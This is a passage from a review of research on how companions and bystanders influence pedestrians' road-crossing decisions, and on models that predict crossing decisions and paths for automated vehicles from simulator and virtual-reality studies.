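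Two people could also set off together because both noticed the same gap. Faria and colleagues' comparison largely accounts for this, because everyone waiting faces the same traffic. A long gap should encourage all of them, not only those next to the first person to go. But friends tend to stand together and may have agreed to cross at the same time, and people standing side by side have much the same view of the road. The ratio may therefore overstate how much strangers influence each other.

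Some pedestrians in the study started to cross and then turned back. Nazemi and colleagues describe them as people who used information from others but misjudged when to go. Nazemi and colleagues also cite the study as finding both that men follow others more than women do and the opposite, so it is unclear from their summary which is correct.

### Pairs at a crossing in Milan

For *Crossing Behaviour of Social Groups* (2017), Gorrini, Crociani and colleagues filmed a zebra crossing without signals for 73 minutes. Of the 585 pedestrians, 65% were alone and 26% were in pairs. Two coders identified companions by signs such as talking, touching and waiting for each other. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so some pairs may have been strangers.

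The researchers then tracked 27 lone pedestrians and 11 pairs. In every pair, one person decided to cross first and the other followed.

| | Alone | First of a pair | Second of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted gap | 3.98 s | 4.36 s | 4.24 s |
| Time spent slowing down to judge the traffic | 2.79 s | 3.53 s | 3.16 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but 11 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of crossing with someone else. The averages and their spread imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to +2.2 s for the difference in accepted gap between the first of a pair and a person alone. A difference near either end of that range would be large, since lengthening the gap by 2 s in the Leeds simulator raised acceptance from about a quarter to three quarters. The Milan result is therefore compatible with pairs being much bolder or much more careful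 than people alone.

The difference in walking speed is clearer. Pairs crossed at 1.13 m/s and people on their own at 1.35 m/s, so a pair takes half a second longer to cross a 3.5 m lane. The second person in a pair also set off an average of 0.69 s after the first.

Together, these delays can greatly reduce the safety margin. Suppose a car keeps its speed and the time gap is 4 s. At the Milan walking speeds, a person alone who starts immediately has a margin of 1.4 s. The first of a pair has 0.9 s, and the second has 0.2 s.

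On the street, the second person to cross decided 0.69 s later than the first, but the gap they accepted was only 0.12 s shorter. Drivers may have made up for the delay by slowing down when the first person stepped out, as they should at a zebra crossing. The second person would be less safe if the driver did not slow down.

Gorrini and colleagues argue that the second person does not merely copy the first, because both spent a similar time judging the traffic. This is weak evidence because there were so few pairs. A person could also look at the traffic for three seconds and still start crossing only because their companion stepped out first.

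### Real companions in simulators

*Crossing the Street in Dyads* (Dang, Cavallo and colleagues, 2017) studied pairs in an immersive virtual environment, where researchers can control who crosses alone and who crosses with company. Gorrini and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people are less careful alone than in company.

In *Social Influence in Pedestrians' Road Crossing Behavior*, Chaurand and Dang (2023) found that a companion can make people either bolder or more cautious about crossing. Participants decided whether to cross a busy virtual street, and half did so beside a confederate, who worked for the researchers but posed as another participant. The confederate always had the opposite attitude to risk. Participants moved towards the confederate's crossing frequency, so cautious people crossed more often and bold people less often. The conference abstract doesn't report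 the size of the change.

The effect of crossing with a friend can also depend on age. In *How Does Crossing Roads with Friends Impact Risk Taking in Young Adolescents and Adults?*, O'Neal, Jiang and colleagues (2019) had adults and 12-year-olds cross a virtual road alone or with a friend. Adults chose gaps more carefully with a friend than alone, but 12-year-olds did not. Pairs of 12-year-olds partly compensated by entering the road sooner and crossing it faster.

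In another projection-room experiment, pairs chose larger gaps than people crossing alone, presumably because two people need more time to get through. The two people in a pair often crossed in the same gap, although nobody had told them to cross together.

### Two people and an automated vehicle in Delft

In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of participants walk across the same virtual reality road while able to see each other. The scene copied a shared space in Amsterdam, an area where pedestrians and vehicles mix without markings or signals. An automated vehicle started 30 m away at 15 km/h and always yielded. The researchers asked participants to cross at the last moment they felt safe.

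All 54 participants, aged 17 to 76, first crossed alone in 12 scenarios. These combined a straight road or a T-junction with two braking styles and three display conditions (no display, a green pedestrian symbol on the windscreen, or a green zebra crossing projected onto the road). Fifty of them then crossed in pairs in six scenarios, which varied the road and the display but not the braking style. The people in each pair started 4 m apart, so one was closer to the vehicle.

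In pairs of pedestrians, the person farther from the vehicle waited about 0.21 s longer for each extra metre between the two when they decided to cross. That person also looked at the vehicle for less time and looked at the other participant for longer before crossing (an average of 0.18 s, compared with 0.06 s for the person closer to the vehicle). Both members of a pair walked more slowly and took a more direct path than when they were alone.

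Feng and colleagues think the other person distracted the participant who stood farther away. This participant may instead have deliberately let the other go first. The delay may also have caused the distance between them, rather than the reverse, because someone who waits while the other walks ahead ends up farther away.

Everyone crossed alone first and then in pairs, so practice could explain some of the differences between the two conditions. Comparing the two members of a pair avoids this problem because both had equal practice.

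The displays reduced the time people spent looking at the vehicle but did not significantly change when they crossed. The road layout did affect timing. After seeing the vehicle, people took 0.36 s longer to start crossing at the T-junction, perhaps because they were unsure where it would go.

Xu (2025) got a different result in a follow-up with 20 pairs, reported in *Studying the Interaction between Vulnerable Road Users and Automated Vehicle*. Pedestrians waited less, looked at the vehicle less and reported more trust in it when they crossed together than when they crossed alone. Participants in this experiment saw each other's whole bodies, whereas those in the earlier one saw only a head and shoulders. Seeing the other person take a first step may make it easier to coordinate, though neither experiment tested this by changing only the avatars.

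### Cautious and daring groups in Spain and Australia

In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) controlled what the other pedestrians did. Fifteen people in Alcalá de Henares and 15 in Sydney stood at a virtual crosswalk with four simulated pedestrians, some of them on the opposite pavement. The participants turned around when an automated vehicle was 30 m away and crossed when they thought it was safe.

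The simulated pedestrians behaved in one of three ways. A cautious group waited until one second after the vehicle had stopped. An intermediate group started crossing when the vehicle had covered 90% of its braking distance. A daring group stepped out when the vehicle was 25 m away and had not begun to brake.

The vehicle also braked in one of three ways: gently from 18 km/h, hard from 30 km/h, or too gently from 30 km/h, so that it stopped only after passing the crosswalk. The researchers measured how far away the vehicle was when the participant entered its lane.

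Spanish participants entered the lane earlier with a daring group than with a cautious one, however the vehicle braked. Australians did so only when it braked gently from 18 km/h. The daring group stepped out when the vehicle was 25 m away, a distance it would take 5 s to cover at 18 km/h but only 3 s at 30 km/h. Australians thus followed the group only when the gap was fairly long.

The statistical evidence is limited. Martín Serrano and colleagues used a 90% confidence level, which allows more false positives than the usual 95%. Within the three braking styles, there were nine possible comparisons between a bolder group and a more cautious one. Five were significant in Spain and two in Australia. About one in nine would be significant by chance.

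The difference between countries is even harder to interpret. Spanish participants usually entered the lane when the vehicle was farther away, which the researchers describe as more daring. Entering early leaves more time to cross, but the pedestrian acts before knowing whether the vehicle will yield. The two sites also used different headsets, and earlier experiments found that the choice of simulator can affect crossing decisions.

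Martín Serrano and colleagues say their findings support the idea that people of Asian origin are more cautious, because 60% of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin. But they did not compare them with the other Sydney participants. They also cite a street study in which Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced by others at a red light. That difference may come from respect for traffic rules, so it is weak evidence about how people use others to judge a gap where crossing is legal.

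Participants generally felt safer with a cautious group than with a daring one, but the group made no difference to how safe Spanish participants felt when the vehicle braked gently. On a 20-point scale, the average effort participants reported was lower with a daring group than with a cautious one when the vehicle braked gently (5.9 versus 6.9), but higher when it braked hard (9.7 versus 7.6).

### A bystander who stands still

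Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *You’ll Never Walk Alone*, tested whether it matters how close a bystander stands if that person never moves and so gives no sign that it is time to cross. Fifty people wore a headset and stood on a virtual kerb with one simulated bystander 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 m away. An automated vehicle approached at 50 km/h and either yielded or drove past, with or without a light display.

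The participants held down a trigger whenever they felt it would be unsafe to start crossing, but did not walk. The researchers converted the trigger data into a risk score from 0 to 100. The average score was 32.3 with the bystander 2 m away and 31.8 at 10 m, and it never differed by more than one point between any two distances.

After each trial, participants also rated how much the bystander's behaviour had influenced their decision. The average rating was 34 out of 100 when the bystander stood in view, between them and the vehicle, and 9 when the bystander stood behind them. The risk scores for these two positions differed by only one point, so people may overestimate how much a visible bystander influences them.

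When the vehicle yielded, the risk score was 2.8 points lower with the bystander in view. This may be due to where the vehicle stopped rather than to social influence. The vehicle stopped 3 m before the first person in its path, so when the bystander was first, it stopped 5 to 13 m from the participant. Pedestrians generally feel more able to cross when a car stops farther away.

All 40 main trials included a bystander, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of a bystander's presence. No bystander stepped into the road, and many participants suggested making the simulated person more active.

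Nazemi and colleagues compared people who were alone on a virtual Toronto street with people who had company from another pedestrian, who stood still, walked across cautiously or ran across. They measured stress rather than crossing decisions. They recorded brief rises in skin conductance, which increases with sweating, and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 10.

| Other pedestrian | Change in stress compared with nobody there |
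|---|---|
| Stands still | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Crosses cautiously | +0.96 |
| Runs across | +2.89 |

The model used data from 108 people. Nazemi and colleagues suggest that participants felt stressed because they wanted to copy the other pedestrian. But several participants expressed shock at the behaviour of the pedestrian who ran, and watching someone take a risk can be stressful even for a person who doesn't intend to follow. Some participants also crossed before they had fully seen what the other pedestrian did.

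### How company could influence the decision

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which predict effects in different situations.

| Mechanism | Whose presence should matter | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Information from movement | Anyone who steps out or holds back | When the pedestrian is unsure about the gap |
| Imitation | People who cross, especially several at once | Even when the traffic is clearly dangerous |
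| Safety in numbers | Larger groups, whether or not they are moving | When drivers can see the group and react |
| Divided attention | Anyone the pedestrian watches | When the vehicle does something unexpected |
| Staying together | Companions | When a gap is too short for both people |

If people use others' movement as information, a neighbour's step should matter most in gaps that some people accept and others reject. It should matter little when the vehicle has already stopped. The Australians' choice to follow only into the longer gap fits this account, as does the lack of effect from bystanders who stand still. (A prediction model that takes nearby pedestrians as input would then need to know whether they are moving, not only where they are.)

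People may also rely on others when a vehicle's signals are new to them. QUT, an Australian university, describes a virtual-reality study based on the idea that pedestrians treat others as role models when they see an unfamiliar display on the outside of a vehicle. If that is right, the influence should fade once people learn what the display means.

Imitation should persist even when people can see the danger for themselves. In *How young pedestrians do explain their risky road crossing behaviors?*, Hashemiparast and colleagues report that young people in Tehran described something similar. One said they had crossed in risky situations because they saw others do it. The Spanish participants who followed a daring group in front of a vehicle that failed to yield also fit this account. However, they had only about 0.6 s between turning around and seeing the group step out, so they may have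 relied on the group because they had not yet judged the vehicle.

Safety in numbers depends on how drivers respond to groups. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, participants said they felt safer in a large group because drivers could see it more easily. The simulator experiments with automated vehicles are a poor test of this belief because the vehicles followed a set course or always yielded, so a group could not make them more likely to stop, even if it made participants feel safer.

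Divided attention should make people slower to notice what a vehicle is doing. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment in which Kwon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes. Participants who crossed with others looked at those pedestrians, and they assessed danger less than participants who crossed alone. In the first Delft experiment, the person farther from the vehicle looked at it less and started later, as expected if they were distracted. In the second, pedestrians also looked at the vehicle less, but they waited less time, which fits greater confidence better than distraction.

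Alam and colleagues found that participants faced roughly along the road for more than 80% of the time, whether or not they could see the bystander. The visible bystander could still have distracted them, because he or she stood in the same direction as the approaching vehicle and the researchers tracked head but not eye movements.

Wanting to stay together gives companions another reason to hold back. One focus-group participant said people feel a little stupid waiting on opposite sides of the road, so they would rather wait for their friends. This should make pairs choose longer gaps, even if each person is as bold as when alone.

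### Why studies disagree about boldness and caution

Gorrini and colleagues describe two opposing theories of how being in a group affects behavior. One is that responsibility spreads across the group, so each member feels less to blame for breaking a rule or taking a risk. The other is that people behave more carefully in a group because they want others' approval. Each theory has support from earlier studies, including studies of people crossing at red lights.

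Both effects could be real, because the presence of others can make a pedestrian either more or less likely to cross. Suppose half of all pedestrians cross in 30% of gaps when alone and the other half cross in 70%. Each then stands beside someone from the other half, and their crossing rate moves 10 percentage points towards that person's. The cautious half now cross in 40% of gaps and the bold half in 60%, but the overall rate is still 50%. Researchers who looked only at this average would find no social influence, and those who recruited mostly cautious people would conclude that company makes pedestrians bolder.

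Other pedestrians' behaviour also affects the decision to cross. Nazemi and colleagues cite one experiment in which people with a daring partner accepted smaller gaps than people with a cautious partner, and another in which pedestrians who waited encouraged others to wait. A study that records only the number of people present could not separate these effects.

Whether pairs appear more careful than people alone can also depend on whether a study measures the accepted gap or the safety margin. If a pair and a person alone both accept a 4 s gap, they appear equally careful by gap size, but the pair has a smaller safety margin because it walks more slowly and its second member starts later. If the pair waits for a 5 s gap instead, it appears more careful by gap size, although the extra second may only make up for the delay.

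### Company compared with a yielding vehicle

Alam and colleagues varied the bystander and the vehicle's behaviour in the same trials, so their effects on perceived risk are directly comparable.

| Change in the situation | Change in risk score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Vehicle yields instead of keeping its speed | −10.7 |
| Display on instead of off | −3.6 |
| Bystander in view instead of behind the participant | −1.0 |
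| Bystander 2 m away instead of 10 m | +0.5 |

Yielding had about ten times the effect of the bystander's position and twenty times the effect of moving the bystander from 10 to 2 m away. These ratios apply only to a bystander who stands still. One who stepped into the road might have had a much larger effect.

In Martín Serrano and colleagues' study, the groups did step into the road, but the vehicle's behaviour still mattered more than the group's. In both countries, participants with a cautious group and a gently braking vehicle entered the lane when the vehicle was farther away than participants with a daring group and a hard-braking vehicle. The gently braking vehicle was also slower, so braking alone may not explain this difference. But the pattern was similar in the two conditions where the vehicle started at 30 km/h. Participants entered earlier with a cautious group and a vehicle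 that braked hard enough to stop than with a daring group and a vehicle that failed to yield.

Part of that last difference comes from how the researchers measured it. Someone who waits for a vehicle that does not yield can enter the lane only once the vehicle has reached or passed the crosswalk, so the recorded distance must be small. A better measure of the group's influence would be the share of people who stepped out before they could tell whether the vehicle would stop, because until then all participants facing a vehicle at 30 km/h had seen the same approach.

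## Predicting the decision to cross from simulator data

In a simulator, researchers know exactly when every car will arrive, so they can give a prediction model the true circumstances of each decision instead of estimates from a vehicle's sensors. *Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) did this with the encounters between drivers and pedestrians in the linked Leeds simulators. Each pair met 40 times, half of them at a zebra crossing, where the pedestrian had priority. The researchers had told both people they were in a hurry.

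The models received eleven inputs. Three described the situation: the car's time to arrival (TTA), whether there was a zebra crossing, and how long the pedestrian had stood behind a bus stop before a tone signalled them to walk to the kerb. The other eight were the age, gender and two questionnaire scores of both the pedestrian and the driver. One questionnaire measured how much people value others' welfare compared with their own, and the other measured how much they seek new experiences and risk.

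Zhang and colleagues predicted whether the pedestrian would cross first or wait. For those who crossed first, they also predicted how long after the tone the person started crossing and how long the person took to reach the middle of the road. They compared logistic regression with a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

| Share of decisions predicted correctly | Zebra crossing | No zebra crossing | All |
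|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.4% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Random forest | 91.2% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

Decisions were easier to predict at zebra crossings, mostly because pedestrians there usually went first. Judging from the published scores, they did so in about nine out of ten trials, so always predicting that the pedestrian would cross first would have been about as accurate as the neural network. Without a zebra crossing, only about 40% went first. Always predicting that the pedestrian would wait would have been right about 60% of the time, well below any of the models. The inputs therefore improved accuracy more where there was no zebra crossing.

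Individual starting times were difficult to predict. Linear regression was off by 0.62 s on average, the neural network by 0.50 s and the random forest by 0.43 s. Tian and colleagues had a typical error of only 0.04 s, but they were fitting the average starting time for each gap size in a stream of traffic. Averaging removes the differences between people, and between one person's trials, that a vehicle has to deal with.

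### What the inputs contributed

Zebra crossings and TTA were the two most important inputs in the logistic regression and the random forest. Zhang and colleagues removed information about the people but never removed zebra crossings or TTA, so their results don't show how much accuracy a model would lose without either input.

| Inputs | Decisions correct, logistic regression | Decisions correct, neural network | Starting-time error, neural network | Duration error, neural network |
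|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 85.9% | 90.2% | 0.50 s | 0.28 s |
| Without questionnaire scores | 85.8% | 88.4% | 0.52 s | 0.32 s |
| Only TTA, waiting time and zebra crossing | 85.5% | 85.7% | 0.69 s | 0.50 s |

With only the three situational inputs, the neural network was no better than logistic regression. Its advantage came entirely from information about the participants.

The way the models were tested may explain part of that advantage. The researchers split the trials at random into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four, so about 32 of each pair's 40 trials were in the training data. The inputs included two ages, two genders and four questionnaire scores, which are nearly enough to identify a pair. A neural network can use them to learn that a particular pedestrian usually waits for a particular driver. Logistic regression cannot memorise pairs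 so easily because it gives each input one fixed weight.

Zhang and colleagues left out the pair's identity because a car will rarely meet the same two people again, but the network may have recovered it from the personal inputs. Testing on new pairs would show whether it did. For strangers, the 85.7% from the situation alone is more realistic than the 90.2%, since a vehicle will not have their questionnaire scores either.

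The three situational inputs still improved prediction considerably. Always predicting that the pedestrian would go first would have been right in 65% of all trials, and predicting this only at zebra crossings would have been right in about three quarters. Adding TTA and waiting time raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points.

### Choosing a gap in a stream of traffic

When several cars are approaching, a model has to predict which gap the pedestrian will use. In *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020) predicted whether the pedestrian would accept each new gap as it opened after a car passed. Thirty people wearing headsets on a treadmill accepted 508 gaps between automated cars and rejected 1,195.

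Always predicting rejection would have been right 70% of the time in these data. A simple model based on observed frequencies was right 76% of the time, but it identified only 51% of the accepted gaps, which are the most important to predict when a car is approaching. Jayaraman and colleagues got better results with a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between accepted and rejected gaps. Its inputs included the vehicle's distance and speed, the waiting time and the pedestrian's movement. The least useful input was the share of the previous second the pedestrian spent looking at the cars.

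Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Analyzing Pedestrian Crossing Behavior at Unsignalized Crossings*, predicted how large a gap, in seconds, pedestrians accepted. Sixty people in Saarbrücken, Germany, walked across a virtual two-lane street with traffic from both directions. The cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 s in each lane. The models' inputs were the person's walking speed, their waiting time, the number of gaps they had passed up and the largest of those gaps.

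The neural network was off by 1.07 s on average and linear regression by 1.09 s. Much of this error would remain even if the pedestrian's decision rule were known exactly. For example, a pedestrian facing one lane of this traffic might always take the first gap of at least 5 s. The accepted gap could then be anywhere from 5 to 8.5 s long, depending on the traffic. The best guess, 6.75 s, would still be off by about 0.9 s on average.

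A vehicle can measure the gap ahead of it, so it needs to predict whether the pedestrian will take that gap, which was the task Jayaraman and colleagues set. The Saarbrücken models instead predicted what kind of gap a pedestrian takes, given that the pedestrian is about to cross. They were also given the full waiting time, which nobody knows until the pedestrian steps out.

People's choices were easier to predict when simulated pedestrians crossed with them. The neural network's error fell from 1.07 s for people alone to 0.89 s when the leader took a risky 4 s gap, and to 0.30 s when the leader took a safe 6.5 s gap. Most participants followed the safe leader into the same gap, so their choices varied little. Many also followed the risky leader, but others waited for a longer gap.

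Another 15 trials per person had a zebra crossing a short distance away. The neural network was 94.3% accurate at predicting whether people used it, compared with 90.3% for logistic regression. This prediction also came late, because the inputs covered everything up to the moment people entered the road. By then, many of those heading for the zebra crossing had presumably begun walking towards it.

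### Training in one country and testing in another

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) added 60 participants who had crossed the same virtual street in Tokyo. The table compares the two groups when they crossed alone without a zebra crossing. The average gaps were calculated from the published errors, which the paper gives both in seconds and as a percentage of the average.

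| | Saarbrücken | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Average accepted gap | 5.9 s | 6.1 s |
| Range containing the middle half of accepted gaps | 3.0 s wide | 2.0 s wide |
| Median waiting time | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Most common number of missed gaps | 3 | 4 |
| Median walking speed | 1.43 m/s | 1.48 m/s |

The Tokyo participants waited longer and then walked slightly faster through slightly larger gaps. They were also less influenced by a risky leader. When the leader took a 4 s gap, the median accepted gap fell from 6.5 to 5.5 s in Saarbrücken but stayed at 6.5 s in Tokyo. The researchers attribute the differences to culture, partly because they got similar results when they compared participants in the same age range. But the study had only one group from one city in each country, so the differences could also come from who signed up.

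To measure transfer, the researchers trained models on data from one country and tested them on data from the other. The figures below are for neural networks tested on people who were not in the training data.

| What the model predicted | Tested in Saarbrücken, trained there | Tested in Saarbrücken, trained in Tokyo | Tested in Tokyo, trained there | Tested in Tokyo, trained in Saarbrücken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
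| Accepted gap, average error | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing, accuracy | 93.7% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path across the road, ADE, from information before entering it | 0.74 m | 0.74 m | 0.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Path across the road, ADE, with information at the moment of entry | 0.45 m | 0.46 m | 0.48 m | 0.53 m |

Gap predictions transferred almost perfectly between the two countries, and the Tokyo model was slightly better in Saarbrücken than the local one. This is limited evidence of shared behaviour, because random variation in the available gaps probably causes much of the error in both countries. Accuracy for zebra crossings fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, which in Tokyo increased wrong predictions by about half, from 5.5% to 8.3%.

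The path predictions transferred well from Tokyo to Saarbrücken but not in the other direction. In Tokyo, the German-trained network's average error was 44% larger than the local network's, and it reached 2.0 m for people who crossed directly instead of using the zebra crossing. Such pedestrians walked fairly straight across in Tokyo but drifted closer to the zebra crossing in Saarbrücken, so a network trained on the German paths would place the Tokyo pedestrians too close to the zebra crossing.

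Most of this loss disappeared when the network also received the distance and speed of the nearest cars and the pedestrian's distance from the zebra crossing when they entered the road. The last input shows where the person stepped off the kerb, so the improvement cannot all come from information about the traffic. The researchers did not remove the inputs one at a time.

Adding the country as an input helped the model less than training it on more data. For accepted gaps, the average error was 1.08 s with separate models for each country and 1.06 s with one model trained on both. Adding the country to the combined model raised the error slightly, to 1.08 s. For zebra crossings, the combined model was right 95.2% of the time without the country and 94.1% with it. The two groups behaved differently, but waiting times, walking speeds and missed gaps apparently gave the models enough information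 about those differences.

### Head movements before the kerb

Most simulator participants start from a standstill at the kerb, whereas people on real streets often decide while still walking towards it. In *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025), 36 people wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that moves in every direction. Each person walked down a virtual alley to a two-lane road 40 times. In 36 of these trials, a car came from the left or right at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h and became visible when the person was about 5.5 m from the kerb.

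The researchers then tested how well walking speed and head-turning speed, in either direction, each separated the trials in which a person crossed in front of the car from those in which the same person waited. The table gives the average AUC for the 32 people they could analyse. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Time since the car could first be seen | Head turning | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|
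| 0 to 1 s | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 to 2 s | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| First 3 s combined | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 6 s | 0.77 | 0.99 |

People who crossed stepped off the kerb about 5.5 s after the car came into view. Head turning was therefore most clearly the better predictor about 4 s before they entered the road. Walking speed became the better predictor about 2 s before they entered, when people who meant to wait were slowing down.

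The reason seems to be that people who had decided to cross looked away from the car to check for traffic from the other side, while those who had decided to wait mostly kept watching the car. This may also explain why looking at the cars did so little to help Jayaraman and colleagues predict crossing. They measured gaze just as a gap opened, when people who would cross and people who would wait both had reason to watch the traffic.

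The 4 s would probably be shorter on a real street. Participants walked at only 0.95 m/s on the treadmill, and the clearest difference appeared about 4 m from the kerb, a distance that takes 2.9 s at 1.4 m/s. Stopping also took about twice as long on the treadmill as in real traffic, which may have delayed the point at which walking speed helped predict the decision. However, Theisen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kloeden and colleagues in which people walked along a pavement with motion sensors on their heads. Head turns indicated that a person was about to cross, on average 3.8 s before they changed direction.

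An AUC of 0.71 is too low for a car to rely on by itself. It is also an average of AUCs calculated separately for each participant, which removes differences in how much people normally turn their heads. A car would have no record of how much a stranger normally does so. Some of the differences between the two signals stopped being statistically significant when the researchers smoothed the head data differently, although head turning remained the better predictor during the approach.

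Theisen and colleagues expect a model that uses head turning early and walking speed later to do better than one that uses only the pedestrian's path, but they did not build such a model. They also did not test whether head turning improves the predictions of a model that uses the car's speed and TTA. Both affected crossing in the experiment, and the car's software would already have estimates of them.

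### How the moment of prediction changes the ranking

In that experiment, head turning was the better predictor after two seconds and walking speed after five. The ranking of prediction models can also change with the time of prediction, so Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, built a benchmark that controls when each model makes its prediction.

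They tested it only on drivers, who changed lanes on motorways, entered roundabouts or turned left across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator. Two of the six models, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are neural networks that predict paths. The other four, including logistic regression and a random forest, predict only whether a driver will accept the gap.

The benchmark offers three moments for the prediction:

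- when the gap opens
- when the approaching vehicle is a fixed number of seconds away
- just before the last moment at which the approaching vehicle could still brake safely

Gaps differ in length when they open, so a model that uses only gap size can predict well at that point. At the second moment, the remaining time is the same in every case, so that model can't distinguish between cases without other information, such as whether the person has begun to move.

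The set of pedestrians tested also changes with the moment of prediction, because the benchmark leaves out anyone who has already started crossing. If 100 people face a 6 s gap and 60 of them start within the first two seconds, a prediction made with 4 s remaining covers only the other 40. This exclusion removes many of the easiest cases. Accuracy figures from different moments are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and recordings.

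Schumann and colleagues score predictions made at the last useful moment with a stricter measure than accuracy. They set the model's threshold low enough to catch every driver who accepts the gap, then count how many of the waiting drivers the model still identifies correctly. If the score is low, a vehicle relying on the model would have to brake for many drivers who were going to wait.

### How the test data change the ranking

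Most researchers choose their test cases at random, so a model can score well by predicting the many ordinary encounters correctly, even if it fails in the few that could lead to a crash. In a test set of 900 easy encounters and 100 difficult ones, for example, model A might be right in 98% of the easy cases and 40% of the difficult ones, while model B is right in 94% and 70%. Model A is more accurate overall, at 92.2% against 91.6%, but model B is much better in the difficult cases, where a mistake is most dangerous.

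Schumann and colleagues' benchmark can therefore also test models on a "critical" set of the smallest gaps that people accepted and the largest gaps they rejected. The researchers concluded that all six models were unreliable in the most safety-critical situations.

The ranking did change in the later case study by Schumann and colleagues. They turned Commotions, Markkula and colleagues' psychological model of road users, into a predictor and made it about 10,000 times faster. They tested it on drivers turning left, entering roundabouts and crossing an intersection, but not on pedestrians.

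The Commotions model's yes-or-no predictions were compared with those of logistic regression in eight combinations of dataset and score. With random test sets, logistic regression was significantly better in two combinations and Commotions in one. With the critical test sets, Commotions was better in six and logistic regression in none. A model built on assumptions about how people decide may depend less on having similar cases in its training data.

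Commotions did not show the same advantage over Trajectron++. Its path errors were smaller in random tests (for example, 1.08 m compared with 1.43 m at roundabouts) but not significantly different in critical tests. In the eight comparisons of yes-or-no predictions on the critical test sets, Trajectron++ was significantly better in two and Commotions in none. Trajectron++ had a slight advantage in the comparison because it received positions in two dimensions, while Commotions received only each vehicle's speed and distance along its route.

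Even random test sets can produce misleading rankings if there are too few of them. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) used the same benchmark to test modified versions of Trajectron++ on motorway lane changes. With ten past positions as input, every modified version had smaller average path errors than the original in the random tests, apparently because the original did extremely badly on one of the three random subsets. With two past positions, the modified versions did worse.

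The critical test is also biased, because researchers can select its cases only after seeing what people did. If most people accept gaps above 4 s, the test set will contain people who accepted 2.5 s and people who rejected 6 s. A model that has correctly learned that more people accept longer gaps will then tend to rank these cases in the wrong order. A poor score shows that the model cannot predict who will behave unusually, but it does not estimate how often the model would be wrong in traffic.

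## Trajectory prediction in virtual-reality experiments that vary the situation

Even when a vehicle correctly predicts that someone will cross, that person's position two seconds later is uncertain, because they may start late, stop halfway or curve around the front of the vehicle. Virtual reality is well suited to studying these paths because researchers choose the situation each person faces and record the person's position many times a second. They can compare a model's errors across situations and measure how much the errors shrink when the model receives the situation as an input, but few experiments have done either.

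### Road, weather and traffic as inputs

*A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2022) was an early attempt to predict pedestrian trajectories in virtual reality. Kalatian and Farooq used virtual reality because recordings from automated vehicles contained very few people crossing mid-block without a signal. They found none in a dataset with 2.5 hours of driving in California, and only 47 in PIE, a set of annotated driving videos from Toronto. Their own experiment, at four sites in and around Toronto, produced 3,276 crossings by 180 participants, who wore headsets and crossed when they felt it was safe.

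The researchers varied six features of the scene:

- road type (one-way, two-way, or two-way with a median)
- speed limit (30, 40 or 50 km/h)
- lane width (2.5, 2.75 or 3 m)
- weather (clear or snowy)
- light (day or night)
- traffic (530, 750 or 1,100 vehicles per hour, or an average of one every 6.8, 4.8 or 3.3 s)

Their network first uses an LSTM to process the pedestrian's recent positions, head direction and distance from the approaching vehicle. It then combines the LSTM's output with the six facts about the scene, and further layers predict future positions from the result. Training penalises errors in both the final prediction and an earlier one based on the movement history alone, which the researchers added to make training smoother.

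For comparison, they trained a plain LSTM on the same history but without the scene. The table reports root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight than ADE does because it squares each error before averaging.

| Movement seen | Movement predicted | Validation error, plain | Validation error, with context | Test error, plain | Test error, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% of the crossing | The rest | 0.134 m | 0.148 m | 0.331 m | 0.328 m |
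| First 50% | The rest | 0.094 m | 0.102 m | 0.302 m | 0.283 m |
| First 70% | The rest | 0.050 m | 0.083 m | 0.280 m | 0.233 m |
| 1 s | Next 1 s | 0.177 m | 0.134 m | 0.280 m | 0.261 m |
| 1 s | Next 2 s | 0.280 m | 0.175 m | 0.412 m | 0.364 m |
| 2 s | Next 1 s | 0.098 m | 0.083 m | 0.308 m | 0.271 m |

When the network was given 70% of a crossing, context cut the test error by 17%, from 0.2795 to 0.2329 m. When it was given only 30%, context cut the error by 0.7%, from 0.3307 to 0.3284 m, although the paper's text gives this reduction as 2%.

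The validation errors, which the researchers used to choose each network's settings, were instead lower for the plain LSTM in all three tasks that involved predicting the rest of a crossing. Its lead was largest at 70%, where it had done worst by comparison in the test. Kalatian and Farooq suggest that context makes a network rely less on the movement history and so handle new data better.

That may be true, but the plain LSTM's error at 70% was 5.6 times as large in the test as in validation, which is a suspiciously large increase. The paper describes the test figures as mean errors over 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. If the researchers averaged over all those passes, the figures include errors from early passes, when the networks had learned little, so the comparison partly measures how quickly each network learned.

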